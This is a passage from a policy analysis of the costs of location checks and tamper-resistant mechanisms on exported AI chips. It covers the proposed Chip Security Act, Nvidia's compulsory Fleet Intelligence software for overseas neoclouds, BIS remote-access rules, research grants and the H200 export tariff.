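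The hardware limit also covers only location checks. Within two years of enactment, and then annually for three more years, Commerce would have to assess possible improvements to the mechanisms. It could require an improvement up to two years after each assessment. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might arrive about four years after enactment, but the last annual assessment could lead to a requirement as late as the seventh year.

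A designer would therefore have to plan chips without knowing what Commerce might require. It could leave room for tamper-resistant hardware that is never required, or leave no room and risk a costly redesign. The assessments might reduce that risk by giving designers early warning. They must cover the cost of each method, including any effect on chip performance, and the cost of defeating it on a large scale. The second figure matters because even an inexpensive mechanism is poor value if smugglers can defeat it at little cost.

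The Act would exempt chips in the United States, ordinary central processors, most network switches, and products not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards. A designer that charges the same price everywhere could still recover part of the cost from American buyers.

The exemption also spreads fixed costs over fewer chips. A $50 million landmark network, the four-year total at the top of IAPS's later range, costs $50 per chip across a million chips. If only a quarter of those chips went abroad and the designer charged the whole cost to foreign buyers, the cost would be $200 per exported chip, or 0.8 per cent of a $25,000 price.

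The Act's main requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so a chip already abroad would not need a new mechanism while it stays with its present owner. Owners would avoid the cost of a retrofit, but spending in the first years would cover only some of the chips abroad.

### Incentives and the waiver

The June text would require Commerce to analyse the cost of the mechanisms and to "develop incentives" for the industry to adopt them. Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule. But the text authorises no money for the incentives, and BIS could not fund them with licence fees because current law forbids it to charge for export licences.

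The Act contains one incentive that would need no public money: Commerce's report must include any recommendations for loosening limits on where companies may export chips that carry the mechanisms. Access to a new market could be worth far more to a chip designer than a subsidy. On the previous section's assumptions, Nvidia earns $18,750 in gross profit on a $25,000 chip, so about 670 extra sales a year would pay for a $12.5 million landmark network. Foreign customers would then be funding the network by buying chips they could not otherwise have bought.

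That trade carries a security risk, because more chips could reach the wrong users if Commerce opened a market in return for location checks and the checks failed. Taxpayers would have saved the price of a subsidy but accepted a risk that does not appear in any budget. The recommendation is also not binding, so a designer could not count on a new market when deciding how much to spend.

The bill would let Commerce waive the requirements, but not for high cost alone. Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips the Act doesn't cover. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before granting a waiver.

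Foreign competition would affect who pays. If customers could buy similar chips from a foreign company without this duty, they would be more likely to leave when an American designer raised its price. In the competitive formula given earlier, with a supply elasticity of 3, buyers pay three quarters of a cost when demand elasticity is −1. If untracked foreign chips moved the demand elasticity to −3, buyers would pay half. The American seller would pay the other half and would have good reason to ask for the waiver.

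### Why the official estimate leaves out most of industry's cost

The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of 1 May 2026 covers the version the House committee approved. The $12 million for ten BIS employees would be spread over six years, starting with $1 million in 2026 and rising to $3 million in 2031. The bill would not provide this money, so Congress would have to appropriate it separately. Otherwise, BIS would have to manage with its existing staff.

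The estimate does not list visits to data centres among the new employees' tasks. If BIS carried out the audits itself, and two people spent a week at each of 200 foreign sites once a year, the visits would take 400 weeks of work and require about nine more full-time employees. At the estimate's average of $240,000 each, these employees would cost about $2.1 million a year before travel. If private auditors did the work instead, companies would pay for it rather than the federal government.

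The estimate also puts the cost of the bill's "private-sector mandate" below $214 million a year. That figure is the 2026 threshold under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, not a limit on industry's costs. The act requires the budget office to tell Congress when a bill would impose large costs on companies or on state and local governments.

The mandate in question only requires companies that need no licence, but help to produce, sell or transfer advanced AI chips, to give Commerce information when asked. The budget office expects them to have that information already, which is a plausible reason to expect a low cost. This doesn't mean that the security mechanisms themselves would cost less than $214 million.

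The budget office does not count the mechanisms as a mandate because it treats them as conditions on an export licence. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence, and the law does not presume that Commerce will grant one. On this view, a company can avoid a new condition by choosing not to export. This reasoning makes legal sense, but it leaves open how much money the company would spend to keep exporting.

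The rule can leave out large costs, as an extreme case shows. The guarantee processor described earlier would cost an assumed $600 a chip, not counting any lost performance. If Commerce made it a condition of exporting a million chips, exporters would face a cost of $600 million, nearly three times the threshold, and the mandate estimate would include none of it. The June text would not direct Commerce to require such a device for location checks, but the budget office's reasoning would apply to any licence condition, whatever its cost.

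The reasoning also depends on the exporter already needing a licence. If the Act covered a shipment that needed no licence, the security requirement would look much more like a new duty on a company that had been free to trade. The estimate does not include the cost of that case. It is a reasonable guide to BIS's additional payroll and the cost of answering information requests, but it omits what designers would spend on firmware and cloud providers on audits.

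### The dispute over cost

Seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected to the original bill in July 2025. They warned leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee of steep costs and burdensome reporting, but gave no dollar figure. They also argued that nobody had shown that location checks would work worldwide or withstand determined attackers, and that a rushed feature could slow chips or create security flaws.

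The associations also pointed out that some data centres have no internet connection, or only an intermittent one, and asked how anyone would track tens of millions of chips and servers, including those already in use. They preferred that enforcement agencies get more money first. Before any mandate, they also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, to study whether the methods would work. Taxpayers would pay for both steps, whereas companies would pay for most of what the bill requires.

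Later versions address several of these objections. A data centre without an internet connection could use audits or attestations. The June text requires only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, and its main requirement does not apply to a chip that stays with its present owner. Commerce would also have to consult technical experts and the industry before writing the rule.

The deadlines have also become longer. Rehman notes that the time Commerce has to require basic mechanisms rose from 180 days in the May 2025 version to a year in the March version, and assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, explains the change. The extra time probably lowers a designer's costs, since the designer can include the work in a planned firmware release. Rehman considers the deadlines far too long, and is unsure that humanity would survive advanced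 AI if basic mechanisms arrived only in December 2027.

The objection about untested technology is stronger. A feature can work in a demonstration and still produce thousands of false alarms across a large fleet, and the associations were right that someone would have to deal with them. But their proposed remedy would not have produced a cost figure by itself. The 210-day report in the June text would produce one, although Commerce would have to prepare it during the time allowed for issuing a final rule.

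Supporters mainly point to the risk of doing nothing. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, contends that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military. This supports having the checks, but it does not show that exporters should pay for them, because the whole country would share the security benefit.

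Nvidia has since supplied some of the best evidence that location checks are practical. Eastland reports that the company and others in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Yet on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking cannot work, at least with a cooperative customer, but it does not show how well the software resists a smuggler.

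Nvidia has much more money at stake than the cost of firmware. It receives the same payment for a chip that a buyer later smuggles as for any other, so better enforcement could reduce its sales. The smuggler in the CNAS paper ordered 2,400 chips, which would bring Nvidia $45 million in gross profit on the assumptions used above. That is enough to run a landmark network, at $12.5 million a year, for more than three and a half years. The loss would be much smaller during a shortage, when Nvidia could sell the same chips to somebody else.

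Legal sales to China are also at stake in the wider debate. Nvidia has told investors not to expect revenue from China, but Eastland reports that the company made $2.4 billion there from less-advanced chips in the three months to October. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, accused Nvidia at a hearing of spending $5 million on lobbying against the Gain AI Act, an earlier bill that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. If Banks's figure is right, Nvidia spent more to fight that bill than IAPS thought the firmware for location checks would cost. Lost sales explain spending of that size better than compliance costs do.

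Companies that sell tracking devices, audits or landmark services would gain customers if Commerce approved their products under the Act, so their assurances about low cost would deserve the same caution as Nvidia's warnings. Large American cloud providers might also benefit. They would have to pay for attestations, but they could gain a cost advantage if their foreign competitors had to pay for audits on smaller fleets.

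## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: free software that overseas cloud providers must run

Nvidia imposed its own location checks without waiting for the Chip Security Act, so its terms as a supplier, rather than a statute, determine who does the work. Overseas neoclouds will have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia gives the software away, so most of the costs of the requirement never appear on an invoice.

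### From optional tool to requirement

Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025 as a voluntary service for data-centre managers. Nvidia said it could read data from customers' chips but not change how the chips worked. This fitted Nvidia's earlier blog post against kill switches and backdoors, which argued for software tools over hardware controls and defended optional features that the user controls. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the tool unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to take part.

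The service became generally available in May 2026, at no cost to chip owners, data-centre operators or their tenants. In November, Nvidia began requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so a provider that refused to enrol could have to wait longer for chips.

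On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about chips reaching China. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia describing the tool as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits".

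Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the chips covered or said what will happen to an operator that refuses, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The obvious penalty would be for Nvidia to stop selling to that operator.

Nvidia reports the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. No outsider has checked this number, and Nvidia has not said how many chips the requirement will eventually cover. For comparison, Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands of chips in its own cloud service, DGX Cloud.

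### How the software works

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that holds AI chips. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the operator downloads the agent, creates an enrolment token that links the server to the operator's account, and runs a command that connects the agent to Nvidia's service. The server should appear on the operator's dashboard within about five minutes.

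The agent then streams telemetry, such as temperature, power use and fault readings, to a service that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia keeps the readings for 365 days unless the operator chooses another period. It has published the agent's source code, so operators can see what the agent collects.

The tool can also attest a chip's identity and configuration, but only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The check runs daily or on request, and an Nvidia server verifies the result. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, sends telemetry without attestation. An auditor of Hopper chips would therefore have to trust software on a server that the operator controls, and a dishonest operator might alter that software to report chips as present after they had left.

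How the tool establishes location is less clear. According to the user guide, operators sort their servers by hand into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. Such labels wouldn't prove where a dishonest operator's chips are. PC Guide, citing Reuters, describes a stronger method, in which the software estimates location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The result is reportedly about as accurate as looking up an internet address. Nvidia told Wccftech in December 2025 that the technology could indicate the country where a chip was operating. Nvidia's technical post of May 2026 doesn't mention the delay method, so auditors may receive measured locations, operators' labels or both.

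Delay-based location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, as reported by Voltgrid News via Tech Times. That figure is for the general technique, and nobody seems to have published a test of Fleet Intelligence itself. With an error of 20 miles, an auditor could still tell whether a chip was in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it was in.

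Like other location checks, the tool cannot find an unplugged chip, but it can show that an enrolled chip has stopped reporting, so an auditor knows which chip to ask about. Somebody then has to find out whether the chip has failed, moved to another site or gone to China.

### Who pays for each part

The only published price is for the software, which Nvidia provides for free. Nvidia's announcement gives no figure for added costs, as Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out.

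| Cost | Who pays first | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the software | Cloud provider | $0 |
| Development and hosting | Nvidia | None |
| Site inspections after delivery | Nvidia | None |
| Installation and staff | Cloud provider | None |
| Disclosure of fleet data to a supplier | Cloud provider | None |
| Customers who leave | Cloud provider | None |
| Audits that use the data | BIS | None |

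Nvidia built the tool partly from its existing software, including its data-centre management and attestation programs, which should have kept development costs down. Storage is also cheap. If 12,500 servers holding a total of 100,000 chips each sent one kilobyte a second, they would produce about 394 terabytes of readings a year. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing that much data would cost about $95,000 a year, or less than $1 a chip. Processing the data and supporting customers would add to that cost.

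Inspections probably cost Nvidia more. The company will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that chips are where they should be. If each visit costs $50,000, the illustrative price used earlier for a private audit, 200 visits a year would cost $10 million. If Nvidia makes $18,750 in gross profit on each chip, it earns about that much on 530 chips.

The cloud provider's direct cost per chip depends on its size. Suppose a neocloud has 10,000 chips, eight to a server, and spends 15 minutes installing the agent on each server. At $100 an hour, installation costs about $31,000, or $3 a chip. Automating the work would cost far less. If the neocloud also spends $100,000 a year on staff to investigate missing chips and prepare for audits, that adds $40 a chip over four years. For a neocloud with 1,000 chips, the same staff would cost $400 a chip over that period.

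The financial cost of sharing data with Nvidia is harder to estimate. The readings show how busy a provider's chips are, and Nvidia both sells to these providers and runs its own cloud service. It could use the readings to judge which customers would pay more, although there is no evidence that it does. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

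Some tenants may also prefer a provider that sends no readings to an American company. The agent collects only data about the machines, but a tenant with a secret project may not want a third party to see when its chips are busy. Investors did not seem to expect heavy losses. Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, names Australia's IREN and the Netherlands-based Nebius as providers that the requirement could affect, and reports that their shares rose about 9 per cent after the announcement. This is weak evidence, because other news may have moved the shares and because IREN, which had tried the tool before its general release, may face little extra cost.

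BIS, and therefore the taxpayer, pays for the audits. Good records could shorten them, but inspectors would still have to test the equipment. The $12 million estimate for extra BIS staff does not cover audits under Nvidia's programme.

### Why Nvidia gives the tool away

The tool has some value to the data centres that run it. At $3 an hour and 70 per cent occupancy, a chip brings in about $18,400 a year. If early warnings about failing parts raised that revenue by 0.1 per cent, the provider would gain $18 a chip each year, more than the $11 a chip that the larger neocloud above would spend. The smaller one would spend about $101 a chip, so it would need revenue to rise by more than half a per cent to break even. Nvidia also benefits, because it collects anonymous data on faults across all the enrolled fleets and plans to use it to predict failures.

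This doesn't explain why Nvidia made the tool compulsory, since providers that found it worthwhile could already have installed it for free. Some may have thought it wasn't worth the trouble, or Nvidia may have needed to show the US government that it could cover every neocloud abroad.

Access to foreign markets is probably the larger motive. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) describes Nvidia's task as tightening surveillance of its distribution channels while preserving its international sales. Companies that resell its chips have the same interest. Richard Rudometkin is a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server seller with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that he was willing to promise to install the tool if that would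 help his customers get approval for chips.

Nvidia also has reason to head off stricter rules. On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's prepared testimony presented Fleet Intelligence as one of the company's measures against diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. If Commerce accepted the tool as a way to comply with the Chip Security Act, Nvidia would be ready immediately, while a smaller chip designer might still have to build an equivalent.

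### Whether buyers pay through chip prices

Buyers can pay for a free tool through the price of the chip. But Nvidia's development cost is a one-off and its hosting cost per chip is small, so neither gives it much reason to change its most profitable price. It has a stronger reason to raise the price if the tool makes the chips more valuable. A provider that expects an extra $18 a year from each chip would pay up to about $74 more for a chip that lasts four years, and Nvidia could try to charge for some of that extra value.

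If the tool instead brings the larger neocloud no benefit, the neocloud will be willing to pay $43 less for each chip, the same amount it spends per chip on installation and staff. If such customers had straight-line demand and Nvidia set a separate price for them, its most profitable price would fall by about $21.50, so Nvidia would bear half of a cost it had told its customers to pay.

If Nvidia instead charges everyone the same price, purchases by exempt companies will keep the price up, and the neocloud will bear nearly all of the $43. It will also struggle to pass this cost on to AI developers, who could rent from an exempt competitor. Large buyers negotiate their prices in private, so outsiders are unlikely to find out which of these has happened.

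### Why American cloud companies are exempt

The requirement does not apply to American neoclouds or to the large general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nvidia does not seem to have explained why. One plausible reason is that American authorities can more easily demand records from a company based in the United States and punish it if it breaks the law. The large companies also have more bargaining power because they buy enormous numbers of chips, and Google and Amazon design their own AI chips.

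The security argument is weaker for data centres that American companies run abroad. A chip in Malaysia is just as close to China whoever owns it, though a large American company would have more to lose from smuggling it.

The exemption gives American companies a small cost advantage. Spread over 24,528 rented hours, $43 a chip comes to less than 0.2 cents an hour. The 1,000-chip neocloud would pay about 1.6 cents an hour, or half a per cent of a $3 hourly rent.

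### The remote-access rule

A chip's location does not show who is renting it. A server can stay in the same data center in Malaysia while its user changes from a local bank to a Chinese AI developer. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies had been able to rent computing capacity abroad on chips they could not buy. The Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, and it took effect on 19 November 2026.

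Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Rented out all year at $3 an hour each, 750 chips would bring in nearly $20 million, so a data centre could still do substantial business with Chinese companies without its supplier needing a licence.

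Much of the checking will fall on data-centre operators, because they know their tenants. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead.

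Operators also need their own licences. Those that already served restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one if they want to continue. An operator that starts serving such customers later needs permission even if its chips are already installed.

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. In the five countries, chips for companies headquartered in the United States need no new licence if someone files monthly reports on the parties, products and quantities involved.

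That exemption could be worth much more to American companies than the one from Fleet Intelligence. A monthly report might take an analyst a day or two, whereas a local competitor must wait for BIS to review its supplier's application. If 1,000 chips reached a finished data centre 90 days late, the operator would go without about $4.5 million in rent, or $4,500 a chip. It would recover some of that rent eventually, since the chips would also retire later, but it would have to pay for an idle building in the meantime. Rudometkin told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

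Providers with many Chinese tenants could lose more. Nvidia has warned neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. If that limit applies to rented capacity, a provider with 10,000 chips that had to cut its Chinese share from 60 to 49 per cent would lose about $20 million a year in rent until it found other customers.

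Nvidia has given up some sales too, at least for now. It reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*). During a shortage, it could sell the same chips elsewhere and lose little, but the providers waiting for them would still have empty data halls. BIS cannot charge a fee for licence applications, so taxpayers pay for the reviews. If BIS gave weight to the use of Fleet Intelligence in those reviews, as Rudometkin hopes, a provider that spent $43 a chip running the tool might avoid a delay that would cost it thousands.

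## Public money: research grants, government purchasing and a share of export revenue

Nvidia pays to develop and host Fleet Intelligence because the software helps it keep its foreign markets. The company has much less reason to pay for stronger features, such as a sealed case that could resist tampering by a government laboratory. If the public wants those features, it may have to help pay for them through research grants, government purchasing or a charge on exported chips.

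### Why chip designers may invest too little

Buyers will pay for security that protects them. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, says in its 2025 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* that AI developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models that a thief could copy as simple files. Demand for such protection has already led chip designers to offer confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip works on it. Petrie and colleagues expect buyers who want this protection to pay for some of the parts a guarantee processor would need.

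A governance feature has to work against the chip's owner as well as against thieves, and few buyers would pay extra for a restriction that someone else controls. Suppose a tamper-resistant case costs $500 a chip. The buyer values its protection against thieves at $200, and the public values its protection against a hostile state at $1,000. The case is worth $1,200 in total, but the designer could charge buyers only $200 for it and would lose $300 on each chip. A subsidy of just over $300 a chip would make adding the case profitable.

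Copying makes the problem worse. A designer that spends $100 million on a secure case needs to charge extra for it, but cannot do so for long if a rival can copy the case for $10 million. A designer can normally keep its methods secret. Petrie and colleagues want the flexHEG design (the guarantee processor and its case) to be fully open source so that rival states can check it for hidden backdoors, but this would also let competitors read it.

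The argument for public money is weaker when a feature opens a market or satisfies a regulator, because the designer then gets some of the benefit. It is also weaker for Nvidia than for a small company. Nvidia sells so many chips that most of the chips using its research would be its own, even if others copied it.

### Government research grants

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, commissioned the three flexHEG reports of April 2025. It does not seem to have published what it paid for them. ARIA has since launched Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme to help AI agents deal securely with one another. (An agent is a program that acts on somebody's behalf.)

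Scaling Trust is mostly about software, but ARIA's plan for the programme lists secure hardware among the technologies it could build on, so a team working on tamper-resistant chips might qualify. ARIA (2026) offers between £100,000 and £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months. Up to another £10 million will go towards an arena for testing AI systems, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Even the largest research grant would pay only about 13 engineers for a year, assuming each costs $300,000 and a pound is worth $1.33.

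Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the first flexHEG report, is programme director for a separate ARIA call. It offers three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs that it is secure. A guarantee processor's firmware would need such proofs. But neither ARIA nor the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, seems to have announced a large grant for verification hardware in AI chips.

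The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded work on secure chips before. Its Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon programme hired teams led by Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, and the defence company Northrop Grumman. AIwire's *DARPA Moves to Secure Chip Designs* (2020) reports that the teams were to automate the process of adding defences during design, because secure hardware was costly and complex to develop. Better tools for this would also make a governance feature cheaper to build, whoever paid for it.

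DARPA has also paid for open designs. CDRinfo's *DARPA Unveils $100M in Electronic Design Automation Project* describes two programmes meant to reduce the cost of designing complex chips, which was then approaching $500 million for a single system on a chip. One of them, POSH, aimed to create an open-source library of circuit blocks. A guarantee processor would fit well in such a library.

DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026) asked for research proposals on cyber security, AI models and AI hardware, with a deadline of 15 May. Part of the request is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers verification. The government had suspended the request by 5 June to resolve a "system discrepancy", according to G2Xchange's *Bordeaux Program Solicitation* (2026).

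AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). It works with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NSF describes the programme's aim as AI that is more reliable, understandable and secure. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026) puts funding at $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year. Its list of topics includes interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, but not chip verification.

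### What philanthropists have paid

Private donors have funded these features more directly. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) reports a grant round devoted entirely to flexHEGs. Donors expected to give $4.1 million, with $2.7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk; and $400,000 from the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson.

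| Recipient | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects) | $1,342,000 |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

Three small companies, Earendil, Amodo Design and TamperSec, were to receive about three quarters of the money. These sums are recommendations, and the fund warned that some grants might not go ahead.

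Longview expected to award another $2 million to $10 million through its 2025 call, which closed in June. It wanted prototypes of location checks and operating licences, cases that technicians could fit to existing Nvidia chips, and teams of attackers to test them. It preferred firmware and retrofits that could be ready within one to five years. Longview does not seem to have published a full list of awards.

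If Longview spent what it expected, the two rounds totalled between $6.1 million and $14.1 million. Paying 100 engineers $300,000 a year each would use that up in roughly two and a half to six months. That is enough to build prototypes and find out which ideas fail, but probably not to develop a product that could go into a million chips. Longview also invited proposals to plan a larger effort on tamper resistance, such as a DARPA programme, so it may have seen its own money as a first step.

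Grants can pay outside teams to develop a retrofit without Nvidia's help, but money for a built-in guarantee processor would have to go to Nvidia or buy its cooperation. Petrie and Aarne aimed for deployment at scale by 2027, and neither approach now looks likely to meet that target.

### Government as a customer

A government can also encourage investment by promising to buy the resulting products. Petrie and colleagues recommend several policies that would create demand for hardware security, but governments have tried only some of them.

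| Recommendation | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Require location checks in export rules | A rule of January 2025 allowed timed checks as evidence; Commerce announced its withdrawal that May |
| Require encryption and tamper response for chips in less trusted countries | The same rule set security conditions for some foreign data centres |
| Add tamper protection and attestation to FedRAMP | No known requirement for AI chips |
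| Require both in chips for high-security government work | No known requirement for AI chips |
| Write standards for tamper protection suited to AI chips | No known standard |

The AI diffusion framework, a January 2025 rule, limited chip exports to most of the world. It would have let approved companies build data centres in more countries if they paid to meet its security conditions, at little cost to taxpayers. The Commerce Department abandoned the framework before most of it took effect, so nobody learned what the companies would have spent.

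FedRAMP is the US government's security approval programme for cloud services. If it required attestation and tamper protection, cloud providers would have to buy chips with these features before they could sell services running on them to federal agencies. Providers would pay first and then try to recover the cost from the agencies, so taxpayers would probably bear much of it. A provider that keeps separate data centres for government work could use these chips only there, in which case the programme would create a small market and leave most AI chips unchanged.

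The lack of a standard is a more basic problem, because an agency can't require a tamper-resistant AI chip until somebody defines one. Longview suggests starting from FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for encryption equipment, but expects AI chips to need new research. NIST could write the standard for far less than the cost of developing the hardware.

An advance purchase commitment would go further. The government would promise to buy a set number of chips at a set price if they passed a test. For example, it might offer $5,000 above the normal price for each of 20,000 chips with a working guarantee processor. The total premium of $100 million would cover the one-off cost assumed earlier, but not the unit cost. Governments and the Gates Foundation used a similar promise, worth $1.5 billion, to encourage companies to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries.

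Taxpayers lose the money if a grant-funded project fails, whereas a purchase commitment shifts that risk to the company because the government pays only for a product that works. A purchase commitment is attractive if the government can tell whether the product works. Clinical trials can show this for a vaccine, but a tamper-resistant case is harder to judge because attackers may invent a new method after the government has paid. The contract would need to include a long period of testing by people trying to break into the case, and perhaps a final payment that depended on the case surviving several years of use. No government seems to have made a purchase commitment for governance features.

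The government could also pay through a defence contract. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what should happen if the US government took direct control of developing AI that matches human abilities. She recommends a verification project in one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, possibly Sandia, and a defence contract with Nvidia to develop the chip mechanisms. The government could use the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia put the contract ahead of its other work.

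That power would address the problem of Nvidia's cooperation, which grants to outsiders can't, but the government would still have to pay the contract price. Hastings-Woodhouse's idea doesn't depend on the rest of her scenario, since she argues that engineers can develop verification technology separately from AI models. She gives no budget, and the government does not seem to have signed such a contract.

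Easier export terms remain the incentive that costs taxpayers least. The United States recently offered Nvidia easier terms for a sale to China in return for a share of the revenue and checks on customers, but the reported conditions did not include a location check on the chip.

### Chip subsidies and tax credits

The United States already spends heavily on its chip industry, mostly on factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing and $11 billion for research. It also created a tax credit for investment in chip factories, originally 25 per cent and now 35 per cent. Under current law, construction must begin by the end of 2026 to qualify for the credit.

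A foundry could claim that credit on equipment it uses to make chips with governance circuits, but it could claim the same credit if the chips had no such circuits. The engineers who design the circuits usually work for a company such as Nvidia, which owns no foundry, and the credit doesn't cover their salaries. The credit therefore does almost nothing to encourage companies to add the circuits.

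Chip designers can claim the general tax credit for research. Under the simplified method, the credit is 14 per cent of a company's qualifying research spending above half its average for the previous three years. Spending an extra $50 million on American engineers in one year, if it all qualified, would earn about $7 million in credits that year. The higher average would then reduce the company's credits by roughly $3.5 million over the next three years, leaving a net gain of about $3.5 million, or 7 per cent of the spending, before other tax adjustments. Taxpayers would therefore pay a small part of the cost without any new law.

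The $11 billion for research looks more promising. Part of it goes to NIST, which has named chip security and provenance among its research priorities. A common design for governance circuits seems to fit those priorities, but Commerce would have to choose to fund it.

### The 15 per cent share and the 25 per cent charge

In August 2025 President Trump offered to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell certain AI chips to China if they gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia's chip was the H20, a slower model it had designed for the Chinese market. The government had restricted its sale that April.

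The offer had no published legal text. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 per cent but had issued no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia warned in a filing that a request for a share of revenue could expose it to litigation and help competitors that did not have to pay. According to Capital Brief, the company had received licences for some Chinese customers by late August but had not shipped any H20 chips under them, so there was not yet any revenue to share.

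In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its more powerful H200, this time in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*, he said the purposes were to "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". He did not mention export enforcement or chip security.

The new charge was an import tariff on Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Trump signed the proclamation on 14 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. Jacobs, in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*, describes the tariff as a way to formalize payments that the administration had already negotiated.

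TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip going straight to China would never reach American customs. The administration therefore required chips bound for China to enter the United States first, where an independent laboratory would test them, as HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* explains. Nvidia would pay the tariff when the chips arrived and then send them on. Chips that stay in the country for American data centres are exempt, so the import tariff works much like a tax on exports. (The detour would also be a convenient time to record each chip's identity or install location firmware.)

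Progress after that was slow. By early February, Nvidia had not accepted the government's draft requirement to check its customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). China also held back purchases to support its own chipmakers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress at a hearing on 14 July that there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

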